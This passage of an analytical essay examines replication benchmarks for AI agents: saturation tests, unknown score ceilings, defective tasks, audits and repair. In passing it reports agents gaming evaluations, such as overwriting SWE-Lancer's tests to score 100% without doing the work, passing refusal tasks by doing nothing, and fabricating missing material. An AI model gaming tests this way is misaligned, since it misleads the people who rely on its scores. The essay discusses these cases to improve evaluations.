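A ceiling matters most when the best agents' scores are close together just below it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. By their measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied were saturated.

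Their test compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. The top five count as alike if

s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 · √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m ),

where m is the effective number of tasks. Nadgir and colleagues applied this to CORE-Bench v1.1, where the best agent scored 100% and the fifth-best 97.4%. The gap is 0.026 and the threshold is 0.124, so the agents are alike.

The threshold is so large because m is the square root of the actual number of tasks, which makes the 39 tasks count as only 6.2. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had such small margins of error that they would rarely have counted as saturated. This adjustment is sensible in a survey but is a poor way to judge what one set of 39 tasks can show. With m = 39, the threshold drops to about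 0.050, but the gap is still smaller, so the conclusion doesn't change.

However, the version with 6.2 tasks was almost bound to give this result, because the fifth agent would have had to fail 15 of the 39 tasks to be distinguishable from a perfect scorer. With m = 39, four failures would be enough. That threshold is probably too low, because the formula treats a perfect score as having no uncertainty, whereas the 95% interval that Nadgir and colleagues report for it extends down to 91%. Since all the agents take the same tasks, one can also compare them task by task. An exact test then finds a difference at the 5% level only if one agent passes at least six tasks that the other fails, with none the other way round. So v1.1 can separate 100% from 85%, but not from 87%.

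Akhtar and colleagues also calculate a saturation index between 0 and 1, which is more sensitive to the effective number of tasks. For v1.1, the index is about 0.85 with 6.2 effective tasks but 0.36 with 39, which they class as high and moderate respectively. When they made the same change for their own 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

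Differences of one or two tasks on v1.1 are therefore not worth explaining. Nadgir and colleagues varied how many helper agents GPT-5.4 could run at once in Codex CLI. With limits of one, three, six and nine, it passed 37, 38, 36 and 38 tasks, respectively. These results don't show which limit is best. A benchmark would need about 440 tasks just for a gap between 95% and 97.5% to reach the threshold, unless it compared agents task by task.

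The other half of the definition, being close to the ceiling, is harder to check. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that models can also cluster at a low score, and that a new kind of model may later score well above the cluster. This causes no problem for v1.1, because an agent has passed every task.

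On PaperBench, AiScientist with GLM-5 beat GPT-5.5 in Codex by 4.3 points on average, but the difference varied so much between papers that its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 8.9. The two are barely distinguishable at about a third of the marks, and without knowing the highest achievable score, one can't tell how much room they have to improve.

### Stalled progress and extrapolated trends

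An unknown ceiling can make steady progress look like a stall. On a benchmark with a ceiling of 80%, agents that solve 50% of the sound tasks in one year, then 75%, 88% and 94% in the next three, would score 40%, 60%, 70% and 75%. Their failures on the sound tasks halve every year. Someone who assumes that 100% is possible will think that failures fell by a third, then a quarter, then a sixth, and may conclude that the method's improvement is slowing.

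Forecasts have the same problem earlier on, when nobody suspects a ceiling. Suppose that scores rise from 20% to 40% in a year and a forecaster fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Two points fit such a curve exactly, whatever ceiling the forecaster assumes:

| Assumed ceiling | Now | In one year | In two years | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 72% | 77% |
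| 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

After one more year, the forecasts for ceilings of 100% and 80% differ by only four points, which a test with a few dozen tasks could not detect. By the time the curves clearly separate, the agents are close to the lower ceiling and the forecast is no longer much use.

Corrections can make AI progress look greater than it is. A trend line that joins an old uncorrected score to a new corrected one would include the 17 points that Opus 4.5 gained from regrading.

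If the best agents fail different tasks, as Opus 4.5 did in its two scaffolds, defective tasks are unlikely to be the main reason scores stall. If the agents all fail the same tasks, someone has to examine those tasks to see whether they are defective or just hard.

The ceiling on scores matters when a low score is used as evidence of safety. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which corresponds to a capable mid-career research engineer. It based this on four evaluations, including PaperBench, where GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. A middling score is decent evidence that a model falls short of such an engineer if the ceiling on those ten papers is near 100%, but if the ceiling is near 50%, the engineer might not score much higher than the model.

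## How can defective tasks be prevented or repaired?

The simplest way to prevent impossible tasks is to include only papers that someone has already reproduced. CORE-Bench did this, but RECLAIM argues that this restriction defeats much of the purpose of a replication benchmark.

### Should a benchmark include papers that may not be reproducible?

Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had run themselves, which makes an agent's failures much easier to interpret. If an agent scores 40% on unchecked papers, it may have missed 60% of the reachable targets, or only half of the targets may be reachable and it reached 80% of those. When a person has already reached every target, a failure can be blamed on the task only if a fault appeared after that check.

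Selection also made the benchmark practical to build. Siegel and colleagues estimate that testing an ordinary paper can take a few hours, which they thought impractical for about a hundred papers from several fields. The developers could run most Code Ocean capsules with little effort because they had the Dockerfiles. Agents at the Hard level don't get these, so the tasks could still be hard for them to solve.

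Salunkhe and colleagues reply that this filter removes cases many users want to know about. A score on papers with working code doesn't show how an agent would do on other papers, and someone who hands an agent a newly published paper can't tell in advance whether its code works. Of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers whose releases their AI classifier verified, only 33% came with code, data and weights. Another 44% lacked the weights and 13% lacked the code.

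RECLAIM also selects its papers, but less strictly. It excludes papers that depend on paid online models or on data behind a sign-up form, and targets that need more than 96 hours on an H100 processor. It takes about equal numbers of papers from its three tiers, so papers without code make up a third of the benchmark. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results by each tier's share of the verified papers corrects for this equal sampling and raises its overall reproduction rate from 27% to about 30%.

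CORE-Bench is better for testing whether an agent can rerun working code. RECLAIM is better for predicting how often an agent will recover a paper's main result from whatever the authors released, but that rate depends on the papers as well as the agent. A benchmark could do both if it kept the unfiltered papers and marked which targets a person had reproduced. The main obstacle is the amount of human work this would require.

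### A checklist for benchmark developers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist with three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. This rules out impossible tasks and shortcuts. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. The third covers what the benchmark's developers report.

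The checklist's recommendations include writing a program that solves each task automatically, freezing the environment at release, and keeping the answers where agents can't reach them. It also recommends investigating odd results from trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, none of which was a replication benchmark. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks were broken because websites had changed. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.

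The checklist was also used to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. For one type of attack, the benchmark's grader checked only that a certain command appeared in the database log, not that it had run. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

Completing the checklist doesn't guarantee sound tasks, though, because how thoroughly developers carry out each check matters more than whether they did it. CORE-Bench, for example, would have satisfied several items in 2024, because its developers had run every capsule by hand and each agent worked on an isolated virtual machine.

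### What each check catches and misses

Developers should write a reference solution, a script that completes the task from start to finish, and run it in the final environment through the same harness and grader that the agents will use. This catches missing data, dead links and answer keys that don't match the script's output. Such a run would probably have exposed the overlong socket path in capsule 0851068. Running the script again every month takes little effort and shows early on if the task has stopped working.

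A reference solution can't show that the question is clear, because its writer already knows what the question means. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The task's instructions specified one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution loaded a different one. The solution could run without error, but an agent that followed the instructions would analyse the wrong data. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks over several rounds without noticing the mismatch.

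The cost of a reference solution depends mainly on the target. According to Huxiu's article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a group called SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each. Smaller targets are far cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed each agent a total of about 2,550 H100 hours for all 100 RECLAIM targets, or about $5,100 at their price of $2 an hour. The labour needed to get each experiment working would cost much more.

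**Repeat runs** show whether an answer is stable. CORE-Bench used three, which is too few whether or not the answers appear to vary. The table shows how its 95% prediction interval narrows with more runs. The last column applies when all the runs agree, and gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next run produces a different answer.

| Runs | Interval on either side of the mean | Possible chance of a different answer |
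|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 standard deviations | 63% |
| 5 | 3.04 | 45% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 26% |
| 30 | 2.08 | 10% |

Ten runs of each of the 45 test tasks, at no more than 45 minutes a run, would take less than 340 hours of machine time, and many machines could share the work. But ten runs on the same machine would not detect the problem with the curve whose value depends on the Python version. It is better to do some of the runs with current packages, since agents at the Hard level will often install those.

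Human attempts are the best test of whether a question makes sense, if the people attempting it didn't write it and can't see the answer, but they are expensive. PaperBench's participants worked for up to 48 hours on a paper and still left much of it undone, so their failures were weak evidence that any part of it was impossible.

Having people review tasks is cheaper than having them attempt the tasks, but it misses more defects. The best-known precedent is SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and 500 were kept. A later audit covered 138 of these that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in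 59.4%. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were faulty.

OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A pass therefore shows that a task is possible, but only if the agent didn't already know the answer.

A paper's authors can supply facts that nobody else has, as they did for PaperBench's addenda. They are less useful for finding grading errors, which depend on how agents will phrase their answers. PaperBench spent several weeks on each paper, and few authors would agree to that for a benchmark with hundreds of papers.

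**Stored copies of data and packages** prevent most bit rot, but at CORE-Bench's Hard level the agent is supposed to install the software itself. The developers could keep this part of the test by running a package server frozen on a fixed date. Agents would still have to work out which packages they need, but an agent tested a year later would have the same choices. The developers would have to maintain the server and include old package versions as well as new ones.

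**AI audits** are the cheapest check. Tu and colleagues give language models a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings, and ask them to look for contradictions. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models cost less than $15. Human experts had already found 24 faults in these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 54% of them exactly, and the five models together identified 83%.

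These audits also raise false alarms. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool on Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had separately proposed their own repairs. The tool found 14 of the 21 faults the maintainers had found, and 14 of its 24 reports on those tasks matched one of those faults. Some of the other ten may have been real faults the maintainers had missed. The tool rated 25.7% of 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks as seriously faulty, but with this error rate the figure is only a rough estimate.

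An audit that only reads files can't show whether a script's output varies between runs or a link still works. Wang and colleagues found more faults when the audit tool could also read the logs of agents' runs. For a replication benchmark, it makes sense to start with a cheap audit of the files, then run the reference solution several times, and save human attempts for tasks that still look doubtful.

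### How to repair a benchmark after release

Some faults will get past all of these checks, so developers need to keep reading logs after release. They should read the logs of passing runs as well as failed ones, because regrading only the failures can only raise an agent's score. Faults that let agents pass may also be harder for AI tools to find. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common choice of main fault was tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The figure from OpenAI's AI-assisted review was 4.1%.

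A correction should apply to every agent. If the fault is in the grader and the developers have kept each agent's submitted answers, they can easily regrade them all. If the repair changes a question or the environment, the agents have to attempt the task again, which may be impossible for models that have been withdrawn.

Developers should give each set of repairs a version number, as CORE-Bench v1.1 does, and every published score should be labeled with its version. To show how scores on the old and new versions compare, developers can run several agents on both. They should include weak agents as well as strong ones, because removing a shortcut may lower a weak agent's score while correcting a grader raises a strong one's.

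Developers should also publish a list of known defects. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of any audit, the unstated requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for announcing how many tasks in its two audits were faulty without releasing a label for each task, so others cannot correct their own scores.

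A second score that excludes flagged tasks can be misleading. On Terminal-Bench 2, Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks their tool had flagged raised agents' average performance by 9.6%. Those tasks may have been faulty, but removing tasks that were merely hard would also have raised the average. Publishing a list of shortcuts could help people exploit them, so developers should first remove or repair the tasks that contain them.

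Held-out tasks address a different problem, that of developers tuning their agents to the public tasks. CORE-Bench's private test set uses published papers that its creators have not named, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Secrecy makes tuning harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding defects. The creators had to remove nearly half of the tasks in their second suite, so they would be wise to audit the private set just as closely before relying on its scores.

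### What benchmark papers disclose

Other researchers can help find defects only if they know how an evaluation was run. The audit of twelve benchmark papers by Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave these average scores, from 0 to 1, for each kind of disclosure:

| Kind of disclosure | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
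| Model settings and date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |

AgentBench scored highest overall among the agent benchmarks, at 0.70. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, scored lowest, at 0.20 each.

The gap in the second row matters most for bit rot. None of the eight papers fully identified its environment by giving a digest, a code computed from the contents of a container image. Some gave only the image's tag, a name that its owner can later attach to a different image, so two people who follow the same instructions a year apart could unknowingly run different software. The last row also matters, because many environment errors or timeouts give readers a reason to suspect the tasks.

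Every zero in the audit was due to an omission, not a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the harness automatically write the omitted details to a file after each run, and they provide patches of about 30 lines that do this for two open-source agents. This is sensible and takes little work, but it doesn't make the tasks sound, because a paper could disclose everything on the list and still have a wrong answer key.

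### Can agents report that a task is impossible?

An agent that finds a dead link can search for another copy, give up or fabricate the missing material. If the benchmark gives no credit for reporting the problem, the agent gains nothing by being honest about it. In Matter's experiments, agents with a clear way to stop and report did not cheat.

But carelessly designed rewards create a new way to pass without attempting the task. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

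A penalty for false reports would help. Suppose that a correct result or a confirmed report of impossibility earns one point, and a false report costs one. Let q be the chance that the task is impossible and p the chance that the agent will solve it if it keeps trying. On average, reporting earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points, so it pays only if

2q − 1 > p.

If the chance that a task is impossible (q) is 80% and the agent's chance of success (p) is 10%, the expected score is 0.6 points for reporting the task and 0.1 for trying it. If q is 50% and p is 20%, the expected score is 0 for reporting and 0.2 for trying, so the agent should continue. Under this rule, reporting has a positive expected score only when the task is more likely to be impossible than not.

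The rule works only if the agent can judge its chances of success, and current agents seem bad at this. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each task. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A benchmark should therefore require evidence, such as the name of the missing file and a record of the attempts to replace it.

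Developers also need a way to tell whether an agent's report that a task is broken is true. They could take a working task, delete a data file that the agent has no way to replace, and test each agent on both versions. The agent would earn credit only if it solved the intact task and correctly reported the broken one. This would measure how well agents recognise missing materials, so it should be scored separately from reproduction.

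If an agent reports a fault in a task that was supposed to be sound, the developers should check the report before awarding any points. The conflicting verdicts in the ICML challenge showed that one agent's report is not enough to establish that a task is defective. If the fault is real, the developers should remove the task from every agent's score, including the scores of agents that didn't notice the fault.

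### Should a saturated benchmark be replaced or repaired?

When the top scores on a benchmark bunch together, researchers often move on to a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues call this "retire-and-replace" and argue against it. Many defects show up only when strong agents get far enough to hit them, so a benchmark may be retired just as its developers become able to repair it.

The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also has defects. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated from an audit that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it.

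Nadgir and colleagues add that measures other than accuracy are worthwhile. Agents with nearly equal scores on CORE-Bench v1.1 still differed in cost and in how consistently they passed the same tasks. In the separate experiment with 20 papers, people working with an agent finished in less than half the time of people working alone. These kinds of measurements remain useful after agents can pass every task.

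Repairing a benchmark won't let it show further gains in accuracy once an agent has scored 100%. Correcting the grader also doesn't help if models learned the answers in training or scaffolds were tuned to the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI now favours new tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It has also called for more benchmarks that are written privately, because these are less likely to end up in training data.

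Whether to repair or replace a task should depend on what is wrong with it. Grading errors and broken environments are usually worth repairing, because the developers already have the tasks and the logs. If answers have leaked or scores are perfect, the benchmark needs new papers. These are easy to find for replication benchmarks, since the large machine learning conferences publish thousands of papers a year. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that they can rebuild it annually. An AI classifier reads the candidate papers, and people audit only a selected pool.

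Replacing the tasks every year, however, makes scores harder to compare across years. One year's papers may be easier than the last year's, so some of the same agents would have to attempt both sets before anyone could interpret a change in scores. The new tasks would also have had less scrutiny than the old ones. It took more than a year, and much stronger agents, to expose most of the known defects in CORE-Bench, so a benchmark that lasts only a year may be replaced before anyone finds its defects.
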